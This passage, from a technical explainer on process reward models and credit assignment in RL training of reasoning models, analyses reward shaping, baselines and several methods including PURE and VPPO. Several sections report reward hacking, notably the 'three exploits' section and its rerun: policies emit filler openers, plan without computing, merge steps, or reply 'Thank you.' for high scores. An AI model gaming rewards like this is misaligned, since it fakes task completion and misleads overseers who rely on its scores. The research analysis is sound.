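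### What the guarantee requires

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the reward it is added to, so it can't replace a verifiable reward. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states this guarantee for cases where outcome rewards are available, provided that the shaping uses the same discount factor as the return and the potential is zero at the end. Without a reward for the answer, every solution to Ana's problem has a total of −0.7, so every policy is equally good. The theorem still holds, but the shaped reward doesn't favor right answers. If the only other reward comes from a flawed judge, shaping preserves the policy that the judge scores highest.

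Some methods break the condition on discounting by design. *SHAPE* (2026) bases its step credit on potentials but makes the discount depend on the length of each segment of reasoning, to discourage long passages that make little progress. If a long segment had a discount of 0.9 and left the potential unchanged at 0.8, its reward would be 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.08. It may be sensible to penalize wasted words this way, but the shaping can then change which solution is best.

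Retraining the PRM during a run is less of a problem. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes over time. The terms cancel as long as each prefix has the same value when the solution reaches it and when the solution moves past it. Developers can ensure this by scoring each rollout with a single version of the PRM.

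Other parts of the training software can matter more. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) says the guarantee needs to be examined separately for learned value functions and reward normalisation. For example, if GRPO adds all the rewards for a solution into one number, subtracting the group's average removes the shared −0.7, and exact shaping has no effect. If it standardises step rewards separately, it no longer uses the rewards the theorem assumes. *TACO* (2026) rewards a model when using a tool turns a wrong answer into a right one. Its process reward has the potential-based form, but it is applied under GRPO's normalisation. The paper therefore calls the theorem a soundness argument for the method and does not claim that the full training procedure preserves the best policy.

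Even when every condition holds, the theorem establishes only which policy is best, not whether training will find it. Setlur and colleagues encountered this problem when they rewarded the prover's success rate after each step instead of the change in that rate. The two rewards are equivalent in an idealised update that considers every possible step, because the success rate before the step is the same whichever step is taken. In practice, the policy learned to begin every solution with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", which earned a positive reward because a capable prover could still solve the problem afterwards. Correct solutions would have earned more, but the policy never moved on to them in several training runs. Rewarding the change gave the opening line roughly zero reward and avoided the failure.

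## How correct steps come to receive negative or inconsistent signals

Step 2 of Ana's failed solution, "The change is 20 minus 12", is correct, and the PRM gives it a score of 0.8. But the step receives a training signal of −0.1 if the reward is the change in score from the previous step, and −3.02 under *DeepSeekMath*'s version of GRPO. If training penalizes correct steps often enough, it makes sound reasoning less likely.

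A correct step should sometimes receive a negative signal, such as when it repeats something the solution has already established or starts an approach that the policy rarely finishes. If the policy succeeds 60% of the time from some prefix, but only 20% of the time after adding a particular true statement, training should discourage that statement. In other cases, the negative signal is unrelated to the step's usefulness. It can come from what the policy happened to write later, from an error in the PRM's scores, or from the arithmetic that turns scores into advantages. Chance variation in later steps averages out over many rollouts. PRM errors average out less well, because a PRM normally gives identical text the same score every time. The effects of the arithmetic would remain even with a perfect PRM.

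### Baselines that penalise late or slightly weaker steps

Suppose the algorithm adds up later scores without discounting and uses the average return over all the steps of the failed and correct solutions, 1.59, as the baseline. Step 2 of the failed solution has a return of 1.3, so its advantage is −0.29. Step 1 is no more correct, but its return is 2.2, so its advantage is +0.61.

The low scores of steps 3 and 4 make step 2's advantage negative. This is due to chance, since the same step has a return of 2.5 and an advantage of +0.91 in the correct solution. Step 2 also has a lower return than step 1 because returns shrink towards the end of a solution, and this effect doesn't average out across solutions. If all four steps of a solution scored 0.9, their returns would be 3.6, 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9. With the average of 2.25 as the baseline, the last two steps would get advantages of −0.45 and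 −1.35 despite scoring the same as the first two.

A separate baseline for each position removes this effect. The average return at step 2 over the two solutions is 1.9, so step 2 gets −0.6 in the failed solution and +0.6 in the correct one, and the two updates cancel. But position is an imperfect way to match steps between solutions of different lengths, because the third step of one may do the same work as the sixth step of another.

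A baseline can also cause problems when the algorithm credits each step only with its own score. *PRPO* reports that a 7-billion-parameter policy trained only on PRM scores measured relative to their mean gave shorter and shorter responses until it wrote meaningless short strings. The paper's explanation is that many small penalties early in a solution can outweigh a later reward. If ten early steps each get −0.1 and the eleventh gets +0.5, the total through the eleventh step is −0.5, so the policy becomes less likely to get that far. The paper acknowledges that its proof of this is incomplete.

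The problem can get worse as the policy improves. If seven of eight correct steps score 0.9 and the other scores 0.8, standardising within the group gives the lower-scoring step −2.65, a heavy penalty for a difference that may mean nothing. PRPO instead uses a fixed mean of 0.5 and a fixed standard deviation of 0.289, the values for scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The same step then gets +1.04. In a comparison on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, both versions reached about 64% on MATH, but the version with group statistics suddenly fell to nearly 0% from the sixth pass through the training data. PRPO attributes the collapse to extreme penalties on good steps that scored slightly lower than the others. The arithmetic is consistent with this explanation, but the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

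Rewards for checked answers can have the same effect when they include a length penalty. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on a model called Metis-1.6, analyses a reward of 1 for a right answer no longer than the median right answer, 1 − λ for a longer right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a fraction p of the answers are right and half of those are short, the long right answers have a negative advantage whenever

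1 − λ < p(1 − λ/2)

With λ = 0.2, this happens when more than 89% of the answers are right. On an easy question, the update discourages all long solutions, even valid ones. The report attributes a decline in training to negative advantages on valid derivations of 1,200 to 3,000 tokens. It proposes raising any negative advantage of a right answer to zero, but its developers introduced this fix after training their reasoning model and did not retrain it. *GDEPO* (2026) proves more generally that a right answer can get a negative advantage whenever the reward combines correctness with other terms.

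A length penalty is meant to discourage needless text, so some of these negative signals are appropriate. *ATTNPO* (2026) tries to penalize only the needless steps. When a correct answer has a negative advantage, the method uses the model's attention to identify steps that are probably essential and sets their advantages to zero, while the remaining steps keep the penalty.

### Noise in score differences

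A score difference inherits the errors of both scores. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in their difference is

√(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14

If a sound step raises the true score by 0.05 and the errors follow a normal distribution, the measured change is negative 36% of the time. A sound step that leaves the true score unchanged gets a negative signal half the time. A serious mistake that lowers the true score by 0.6 almost always still produces a measured drop. Score differences can therefore identify large errors quite well while giving nearly random signals to ordinary steps, which make up most of a good solution.

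An error in the PRM's score for one prefix also affects the rewards for two steps, in opposite directions. If the PRM underrates the prefix ending in step 2 by 0.1, the reward for step 2 is 0.1 too low and the reward for step 3 is 0.1 too high. The two errors cancel if every step gets credit for all later changes as well as its own, but not if each step gets credit only for its own. Ignoring any change smaller than 0.28, twice the standard deviation of the noise, would remove about 95% of the false signals on neutral steps, but it would also miss mild mistakes.

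Errors in neighbouring scores are unlikely to be fully independent. A PRM that overrates every prefix of a solution by 0.1 makes no error in the differences between scores. If each score's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 and neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, the difference is exactly as noisy as a single score. At a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference's error falls to about 0.045. The accuracy of the differences therefore depends on how consistently a PRM scores successive prefixes, as well as on how accurate each score is.

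### Scores that do not cohere

Ordinary PRM training treats each step as a separate classification problem, so nothing requires neighbouring scores to be consistent. *TDRM* (Zhang, Cai et al., 2025) addresses this with temporal-difference learning, which trains each score to predict the next one. In its simplest form, the target for a step is any immediate reward plus the PRM's score for the following prefix, multiplied by a discount factor γ. The target for the last step is the actual outcome.

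Suppose γ = 1 and there are no rewards before the end. In Ana's failed solution, step 2's target is 0.2, the score of the wrong step that follows. In the correct solution, the same step's target is 0.9. If the two continuations are equally common, step 2's score moves towards their average, 0.55. Step 1's score also moves towards 0.55, because step 2 always follows it here. The change in score is then 0 at step 2 instead of −0.1, +0.35 at the correct version of step 3, and −0.35 at the wrong version. After this training, the PRM predicts success, and its scores change where the solutions diverge.

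TDRM's own targets are more complicated. Each correct step has a reward between 1 and 2, and each wrong step a reward between −10 and 0, depending on its length. The target is the sum of the rewards for one or more steps and the next score, limited to the range from 0 to 1. As the formula is written, looking one step ahead gives every correct intermediate step a target of 1, whatever follows it. The version used for reinforcement learning looks three steps ahead, so if Ana's mistake in step 3 had a reward of −5, the target for step 2 would be 0. This can teach the PRM to give a low score to a correct step just before an error.

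TDRM produced smoother scores than a conventionally trained PRM. Its mean temporal-difference error, which is the gap between a score and its one-step target, was 0.174, compared with 0.281. Its local Lipschitz constant, which measures how sensitive the score is to the difference between neighbouring prefixes, averaged 0.274, compared with 0.333. But smoother scores are not necessarily more accurate. A PRM that gave every unfinished solution the same score would be very smooth but useless for assigning credit.

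Zhang, Cai and colleagues then trained eight policies on 2,500 questions from MATH. The figures below are the average accuracies of four of those policies across five mathematics test sets.

| Starting model | Checked answers only | Conventional PRM only | TDRM and checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 23.3% | 0.0% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43.2% | 46.4% | 49.7% |
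| GLM4-9B | 40.8% | 37.8% | 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.9% | 45.6% | 47.6% |

TDRM had the highest average for all eight models, but it was combined with checked answers while the conventional PRM was used alone. The comparison therefore does not isolate the benefit of coherent scores. Some gains are also fragile. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, almost all the improvement over checked answers comes from four more correct answers on the 30-question AIME.

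More importantly, the training did not use the scores step by step. Zhang, Cai and colleagues took the PRM's score near the end of a solution and merged it with the checked-answer reward:

reward = a × PRM score + (1 − a) × checked-answer reward

The best value of a was 0.2. (The paper's pseudocode swaps the two weights, but its discussion of the results supports this version.) GRPO gave every token in the solution the same advantage, so the experiment provides no evidence that smoother scores improve credit for individual steps. It suggests that a forecast of success can usefully supplement an answer check.

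*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) applies a similar idea to reward models trained on people's preferences between two responses. Training usually uses only the score at the last token, so earlier scores are mostly noise. The paper adds two terms to the training loss. The first penalises the squared difference between each intermediate score and the final score, and the second penalises the squared difference between neighbouring scores. In both terms, the later score is a fixed target, so training adjusts only the earlier one. The method needs no step labels, whereas TDRM's step rewards depend on them.

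The resulting 32-billion-parameter model identified the better response from the first half of each response 88.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% for a conventional reward model of the same size. Accuracy on complete responses barely changed. In one example, a language model asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers wrote 10 instead of 8. The reward model's score fell sharply at that token, then partly recovered as later numbers were correct. An 8-billion-parameter version trained only on the correctness of final answers reached an average F1 of 44.9 on ProcessBench, slightly better than other methods without step labels but far below the 78.3 of Alibaba's largest PRM.

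Coherence was only approximate because the intermediate scores still had errors correlated with the text. Nikulkov also warns that score changes from one token to the next may be too noisy to use as rewards, and suggests combining them over sentences or steps. Suppose each of ten tokens raises the true score by 0.02, and the difference between any two scores has an error of about 0.14. The error is about seven times the true change for a single token, but smaller than the true change of 0.2 over all ten.

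In Nikulkov's PPO experiments, one network supplied both the reward for a complete response and the value function's predictions. This cut peak memory by 27% and time per update by 19% without making the policy worse. The experiments support using coherent scores as a baseline, which is less demanding than using changes in those scores directly as step rewards.

### Step scores that disagree with the answer

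Even accurate step scores can conflict with the reward for the final answer. Steps 1 and 2 of Ana's solution are sound, but her answer is wrong. In other solutions, flawed steps lead to a right answer. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) compared existing rewards with independent judgements of the steps. Nearly correct solutions got rewards close to those of thoroughly bad ones, and lucky guesses got rewards similar to those of sound solutions.

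It is unclear how often models reach right answers through flawed reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used the language model Claude to examine solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of those with right answers. In one example, the task is to find a counterfeit among coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The solution begins by weighing the first two against the last two. The sides would be unequal even if every coin were genuine, so its later deductions are baseless, but its final answer of two weighings is correct. By contrast, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), which used Gemini as the judge, found that the correctness of the answer and the correctness of the reasoning very rarely differed on MATH-500. Differences in the problems, the models solving them and the strictness of the judges could all explain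 the gap.

In any one failed rollout, ordinary GRPO blames the sound steps along with the error. PRPO tries to correct this by adding two advantages for each token. The first is the PRM's score for the token's segment, standardised with the fixed values described above. The second is the outcome reward minus the group average, which is the same for the whole solution. Suppose right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn −1, and half of the group is right. The steps of Ana's failed solution then get:

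| Step | Process advantage | Outcome advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.38 | −1 | 0.38 |
| 2 (correct) | 1.04 | −1 | 0.04 |
| 3 (error) | −1.04 | −1 | −2.04 |
| 4 (builds on the error) | −0.69 | −1 | −1.69 |

This protects the sound steps only if failure is fairly common. If seven of eight solutions are right, the failed one has an outcome advantage of −1.75, and its first two steps, though sound, get −0.37 and −0.71.

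With PRPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 64.4% on a 500-question MATH test, compared with 61.2% for ordinary GRPO. A simpler method that added the average PRM score to the outcome reward reached 64.0%, two questions fewer than PRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 72.0% with PRPO, 71.0% with the simpler method and 69.8% with GRPO. Most of the gain on MATH thus seems to come from using a PRM at all, with finer-grained credit assignment adding little.

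The placement of segment boundaries mattered far more. PRPO divides a solution at up to five points where the policy was most uncertain about the next token. Accuracy fell to 29.8% with segments of equal length and to 2.4% with random boundaries. PRPO suggests that accuracy collapsed because a badly placed boundary can put a correct step and a wrong one in the same segment, so that both get the same signal.

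Ye and colleagues use PRM scores to select training data rather than as rewards. Their method, the Process Consistency Filter (PROF), generates more solutions than it needs, then ranks the right and wrong ones separately by average step score. It keeps the right solutions with the highest averages. For wrong solutions, it keeps either a random selection or those with the lowest averages; the second option removes failed solutions with many sound steps. PROF balances the numbers of right and wrong solutions as closely as possible, and also discards right solutions with only one step or too many steps. GRPO then trains on the remaining solutions, using only checked answers as the reward.

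In the sample that Claude examined, PROF discarded the lower-ranked half of the solutions with correct answers. This removed 65.88% of those with flawed reasoning, whereas discarding half at random would have removed about 50%. Filtering reduced the share of solutions with flawed reasoning from about 26% to 18%, a useful but modest improvement.

These are the average accuracies over five test sets after training:

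| Starting model | Checked answers only | Average PRM score added to the reward | PROF, right solutions filtered | PROF, both filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Filtering the correct solutions helped all three models. Filtering the incorrect ones as well helped only the 7-billion-parameter model, and Llama did worse with it than with no filtering. In further tests on the two Qwen models, filtering only the incorrect solutions helped less than filtering only the correct ones. Removing solutions that reach the right answer by luck seems to matter more than avoiding penalties for sound steps in incorrect solutions. Ranking all the solutions together was the worst option tested, probably because incorrect solutions often contain enough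 sound steps to get a high average score.

PROF requires extra computation, but it outperformed GRPO even when Ye and colleagues matched the total computation. Among test-set solutions with correct final answers, Claude found flaws in 6% after PROF training and 8% after GRPO training. PROF still gives the same advantage to every token of a solution it keeps, so it changes how often correct steps are penalised but does not score them separately from errors in the same solution.

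*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the PRM's scores as rewards but centres them among the wrong solutions to each question. If two wrong solutions have process scores of 0.55 and 0.75, their bonuses are −0.1 and +0.1. The better failure gets a milder penalty, but wrong solutions as a group gain nothing from sounding plausible. (Other methods give credit directly to the steps before the first error.)

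### Reasoning that corrects itself

Models trained for long reasoning often make a mistake, notice it and fix it. Suppose the policy continues Ana's solution after "20 minus 12 is 6" by writing "Wait, 20 minus 12 is 8" and then "Half of 8 is 4". The three meanings of a step score now disagree about the steps after the mistake:

| Step | Step correctness | Prefix correctness | Answer probability (illustrative) |
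|---|---|---|---|
| 3: 20 minus 12 is 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4: Wait, 20 minus 12 is 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5: Half of 8 is 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A PRM that learns prefix correctness gives the correction a low score, so using this score as a reward discourages the policy from correcting itself. Jia and colleagues use this convention, in which one wrong step makes the whole solution wrong. If the PRM instead predicts answer probability and the reward is the change in score, the mistake gets −0.75 and the correction gets +0.75. This encourages the correction, but the policy gains nothing overall by making a mistake just to fix it.

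*Beyond the First Error* (2025) proposes labels for such solutions. A step that builds on a mistake counts as wrong, while a step that corrects it or starts a sound new approach counts as right. "Half of 6 is 3" would be labelled wrong under this rule, even though it is true on its own. Labelling steps from sampled continuations has the opposite problem, because the original mistake gets credit when a later step repairs it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to detect these repairs and counts the continuation as a failure when labelling the step that needed repair.

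The experiment by Dontsov and colleagues, in which PRM guidance helped conventional mathematics models but not long-reasoning ones, suggests that existing PRMs handle long reasoning badly. At each step, a model proposed five continuations and the software kept the one that Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter PRM scored highest. For the three models trained for long reasoning, the results were:

| Model | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | Minerva Math |
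|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 51% → 48.4% | 74% → 72.8% | 34% → 29.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% → 46.1% | 72% → 70.0% | 15% → 14.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 24% → 41.5% | 54% → 49.4% | 15% → 14.0% |

Accuracy fell in eight of the nine cases. The exception is a large gain for DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B on OlympiadBench, which does not fit the paper's conclusion about such models.

To look for an explanation, Dontsov and colleagues trained simple linear models to predict the PRM's scores from each layer's activity. For text from long-reasoning models, the predictions were already good at the second layer (R² above 0.6), while for conventional solutions they became accurate only in the later half of the network. This suggests that the PRM may judge long reasoning by surface features. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into separate features, and found 50 that were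 much more active on text from long-reasoning models. Forty of these responded to elements such as spacing, punctuation and special characters.

However, Dontsov and colleagues selected those features because they distinguish the two kinds of text, which also differ in formatting. They did not test whether changing the features would change the scores. The experiment also did not separate self-correction from other differences in style, and it involved selecting steps rather than training a policy. It shows that a PRM can score long reasoning unreliably, but the cause remains uncertain.

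*Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Hierarchical Reward Model (HRM), a PRM meant to recognise corrections. HRM learns from single steps and from pairs of neighbouring steps merged into one. A merged pair is labelled positive if its second step is positive, and negative otherwise, so "20 minus 12 is 6. Wait, 20 minus 12 is 8" would count as positive. After training, HRM still scores one step at a time.

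In PRM800K, a neutral step is correct but makes no progress. Under this rule, a positive step followed by a neutral one becomes a negative pair, even though both steps are correct. Wang, Jiang and colleagues label two neutral steps in a row as negative to discourage reasoning that goes nowhere. PRM800K's labelers also usually stopped at the first mistake, so the dataset contains few steps after a mistake and few examples of real corrections.

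One test used either HRM or an ordinary PRM to choose each step from N candidates written by a 72-billion-parameter model. As N rose from 2 to 24, accuracy on problems from PRM800K rose from 72.2% to 80.0% with HRM and fell from 70.0% to 57.7% with the ordinary PRM. All the accuracies reported for this test are multiples of one ninetieth, which suggests a test set of about 90 problems. In a larger test on MATH-500, with automatically labelled training data and 512 candidates, HRM reached 73.6% and the ordinary PRM 68.8%. On the easier GSM8K, the gap was less than one percentage point.

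These gains may not come from recognising corrections, because merging steps also gives HRM about 30% more training examples and makes it less sensitive to where one step ends and the next begins. Wang, Jiang and colleagues did not use HRM for reinforcement learning because of the compute required, so it is unknown whether training on its scores would lead a policy to fix its mistakes or to make extra mistakes in order to fix them.

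## Credit based on the weakest step or the first error

Adding up a PRM's step scores lets small differences between sound steps affect the total, even though those differences may mean nothing. Two methods use less of the PRM's output. PURE (Process Supervised Reinforcement Learning) values a solution by its lowest step score, and Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO) uses the scores only to find the first error.

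### PURE and the lowest score

Cheng and colleagues presented PURE at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2025. Developers often rank finished solutions by their lowest step score, and PURE makes that score the goal of training too. If step w has the lowest score in a solution of n steps, the return of step t is:

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w
Gₜ = 0 if t > w

Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that lowest score as its return, on the grounds that the earlier text led the policy to write the worst step. Later steps get a return of 0 because they do not affect the minimum. For Ana's failed solution, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3, the returns are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.

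To avoid rewriting the software that computes returns, Cheng and colleagues reweight the scores first and then add them up as usual with γ = 1:

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

The temperature T controls how much of the weight goes to low scores. As T approaches 0, the lowest score gets all of it and the returns match the rule above. The main experiments used T = 0.1, which gives:

| Step | PRM score | Weight | Reweighted score | Return |
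|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.228 |
| 2 (correct) | 0.8 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.228 |
| 3 (error) | 0.2 | 0.729 | 0.146 | 0.226 |
| 4 (builds on the error) | 0.3 | 0.268 | 0.080 | 0.080 |

The correct solution has a total of 0.827. Inserting two filler steps that each score 0.9 raises the failed solution's total from 0.228 to 0.229, whereas under sum-form credit it rose from 2.2 to 4.0. The failed solution would need about 12,000 filler steps to match the correct one's total. Low-scoring filler, such as the one-word steps in Gao and colleagues' experiment, would usually reduce the total.

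This protection depends on a low temperature. With T = 1, the weights are nearly equal, the failed solution's total is 0.46, and the two filler steps raise it to 0.57. On one model, Cheng and colleagues got average accuracies of 42.8% with T = 0.01, 45.6% with T = 0.1 and 42.8% with T = 1. But the five benchmark scores for T = 0.1 are identical to those in the main results for a different run, trained without checked answers, so they may be a copying mistake.

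When all scores are positive, the zero for later steps gives step 4 a lower return than step 3. Subtracting a common baseline then penalises step 4 more than step 3, where the mistake was made. Cheng and colleagues' own PRM avoids this problem because it can give wrong steps negative scores. If Ana's scores were rescaled to run from −1 to 1, they would be 0.8, 0.6, −0.6 and −0.4, and the returns would be −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.05. Step 4 would then get almost no penalty, but the two correct steps would be penalised as much as step 3. PURE therefore does little to protect correct steps in a failed solution. Cheng and colleagues consider this acceptable because a verifiable reward also penalises every step when the final answer is wrong.

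Taking the minimum creates its own length incentive, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. A policy that writes only step 1 of Ana's solution gets 0.9, more than the correct solution gets. Without a reward for the answer, min-form credit therefore favours stopping after one high-scoring step.

### What happened in training

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. (It reached an average F1 of 57.5 on ProcessBench.) They then used PURE to train three of Alibaba's base models on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems, with eight solutions to each question. The baseline for each solution came from the other seven, and was separate for PRM scores and checked answers. These are the average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks:

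| Base model | Before training | Checked answers only | PRM only | PRM, with checked answers for a tenth of the problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Min-form training on PRM scores alone roughly matched training on checked answers. Runs that used the PRM needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

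With sum-form credit, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at update 25, whether or not a tenth of the problems had checked answers, while the min-form runs were stable for more than 200 updates. By update 80, average accuracy with sum-form credit was around 30%, well below where the model had started.

However, *Logs of PURE*, the project's own training log, records a sum-form run that did not collapse. That run used checked answers for all 8,000 problems and reached an average of 51.2%, compared with 50.9% for the min-form run with the same number of checked answers. So the choice between sum and minimum mattered a great deal when the PRM supplied most of the reward, but made no visible difference when every answer was checked.

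Min-form credit delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In the PRM-only run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, hacking began at update 270, when the PRM reward kept rising while the share of right answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in all their PRM-only experiments. The accuracies in the table come from the best checkpoint of each run, so the 49.3% was measured before the hacking began. A developer with no checked answers would have trouble knowing when to stop training.

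The most impressive number is the 53.3%, which is five points above training on checked answers alone. Nearly all of that gap comes from AMC23, a set of problems from the AMC competition:

| Benchmark | Checked answers only | PRM and a tenth of the answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79.4% | 82.6% | +3.2 |
| Minerva Math | 36.8% | 37.1% | +0.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 41.8% | 44.1% | +2.3 |
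| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 20.0% | −3.3 |
| AMC23 | 60.0% | 82.5% | +22.5 |

Without AMC23, the averages are 45.3% and 46.0%. AMC23 has only 40 questions, so the 22.5 points amount to nine questions. *Logs of PURE* reports AMC23 scores of 65.0%, 67.5%, 72.5% and 82.5% for runs with different numbers of problems and checked answers, with no clear pattern. It concludes that more data and more checked answers do not necessarily help, but with a benchmark this small, chance is at least as good an explanation for the scores.

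The gains on the other two base models were 3.8 and 2.7 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, the gain was spread over four of the five benchmarks. So combining the two rewards probably helps, but by less than the headline figure.

### Three exploits

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which their policies learned to exploit the PRM. Each has a different cause.

The first was to plan without solving. When asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, one policy wrote seven titled steps about which identities to apply and never calculated a number. Planning steps scored higher than calculation steps because mistakes are harder to make in a plan, and sum-form credit widened the gap. In one nine-step solution, the first three steps were planning and the rest contained errors. Sum-form credit made the planning more likely and the faulty calculations less likely, so the policy could improve its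 reward by dropping the calculations. Min-form credit made all nine steps less likely, with the largest drop for the first wrong step.

The second exploit was to write the whole solution as one step. An early version of the algorithm used the average step reward of the other solutions as a baseline and subtracted it once for every step. If that average is 0.1, a solution with a total reward of 0.8 gets 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 when written in four steps and 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 when written in one. The software recognised steps by the blank lines between them, so the policy stopped writing blank lines. The PRM then gave a single score to the entire solution, which defeats its purpose. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by computing the baseline over tokens and dividing by the maximum permitted length, which is the same for every solution.

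The third exploit was to write nothing useful. Policies answered mathematics questions with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or an empty reply, and got high scores. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the PRM's design: it scores each step from only the question and the text so far, so the score can't reflect whether a solution follows. A greeting contains no mathematical error and might be a fine opening to a longer reply. This was the most common exploit in PRM-only training, and it caused the failure at update 270. Basing credit on the minimum step score probably makes the problem worse, because a reply with one harmless step has no later step to lower its score.

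They addressed the third exploit with the small share of checked answers, since an empty reply always gets 0 for correctness. They also suggested using PRMs that write out their reasoning before scoring, but did not test one.

### A rerun with other PRMs

The remedy worked poorly in a later experiment. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) ran PURE's code on the same three base models with their own PRMs, including a conventional one trained on the human labels in PRM800K. All three models learned to exploit this conventional PRM, even with checked answers for a tenth of the problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so in fewer than 50 updates. The models ended up writing empty or nearly empty replies, which the PRM scored at about 0.65. In one comparison on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the exploit appeared earlier with the checked answers than without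 them.

The other PRM learned from the same solutions without the labels, by placing the first error where a general-purpose language model rated it most plausible. With this PRM as the only source of reward, both specialised mathematics models finished training with no sign of reward hacking. Qwen2.5-7B did begin reward hacking, but at around update 100, compared with update 30 under the conventional PRM.

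The policy wrote one correct opening step and stopped, which earns a high score when a solution is scored by its weakest step. For example, when asked to find a coefficient of a parabola through two points, it wrote only that it would start by using the two points, and scored 0.98.

Gadetsky and colleagues then trained a third PRM conventionally, but on labels from the unsupervised one. The policy stopped giving empty replies and instead packed a full solution into a single step. They conclude that the labels affect which exploit appears more than the training procedure does. PURE's stability evidently depends a lot on the particular PRM, and a tenth of the answers is not always enough to keep it stable. Jia and colleagues, who apply the same weakest-link idea to training the PRM itself, still call its use in reinforcement learning an open problem.

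### Repetition that passed the answer check

Checked answers also have a weakness, because the answer checker can accept long, repetitive solutions as correct. In a separate run on Qwen2.5-7B, Cheng and colleagues doubled the PRM rewards and kept checked answers for a tenth of the problems. For the first 360 updates, the only highly repetitive solutions were wrong, and they did no damage. At update 361, the checker accepted long, repetitive solutions for the first time, and by update 365 training had collapsed.

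The checker looks only at the final answer, so it rewarded the repetition along with everything else in those solutions. The PRM did not penalize the repetition either, and Cheng and colleagues think this is because its training data contained no such text. They tried giving 0 to any right answer whose repetition score was above a threshold. This did not help much because the score measured only word-for-word repetition, and the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms. The timing makes their explanation plausible, although it comes from a single run with unusually strong PRM rewards.

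### VPPO and the sound part of a failed solution

*Save the Good Prefix*, published in January 2026, introduces VPPO, which uses PRM scores only to locate the first error and then discards them. The paper's objection to the scores is that nobody can say whether 0.7, for example, is the right score for a step. The position of the first error does have a correct answer, and benchmarks such as ProcessBench test whether a PRM can find it.

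The paper first measures how much of a failed solution is worth saving. According to Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter PRM, 88% of 3,000 failed rollouts from a 4-billion-parameter policy began with at least one correct step. On average, the correct opening steps made up 34% of a rollout's steps.

A second test took 30 questions from the 2025 AIME. The policy wrote 32 solutions to each, and then 32 continuations from the sound part of each failed solution. On eight questions, all 32 original solutions failed but some continuation succeeded. The reverse happened on one question. The comparison is uneven, because a question with 32 failures could get up to 1,024 continuations, and many of the eight might also have been solved with 1,000 fresh attempts.

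VPPO calls the PRM only when the final answer is wrong. The first step with a score below 0.8 counts as the first error. The reward rule is then:

- 1 at the last token of a solution with a right answer
- α at the last token of the rewarded prefix, if the answer is wrong
- 0 everywhere else

The main experiments used α = 0.5. With no discounting, each token in a correct solution has a return of 1. In a wrong solution, tokens in the rewarded prefix have a return of 0.5 and later tokens have a return of 0. The baseline averages returns over the tokens in each solution, then over the group. VPPO does not divide by the standard deviation, which can be tiny when returns vary within a solution.

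In Ana's failed solution the first error is step 3, so the sound part is steps 1 and 2. (It is a close call, since step 2 scores exactly 0.8.) Suppose all the failed solutions in a group of eight look like this one, with steps of equal length and the whole sound part rewarded. The advantages depend on how many of the eight are right:

| Right solutions | Baseline | Right solutions' steps | Steps 1 and 2 of a failed solution | Steps 3 and 4 |
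|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0.25 | none | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.34 | +0.66 | +0.16 | −0.34 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.63 | +0.38 | −0.13 | −0.63 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.91 | +0.09 | −0.41 | −0.91 |

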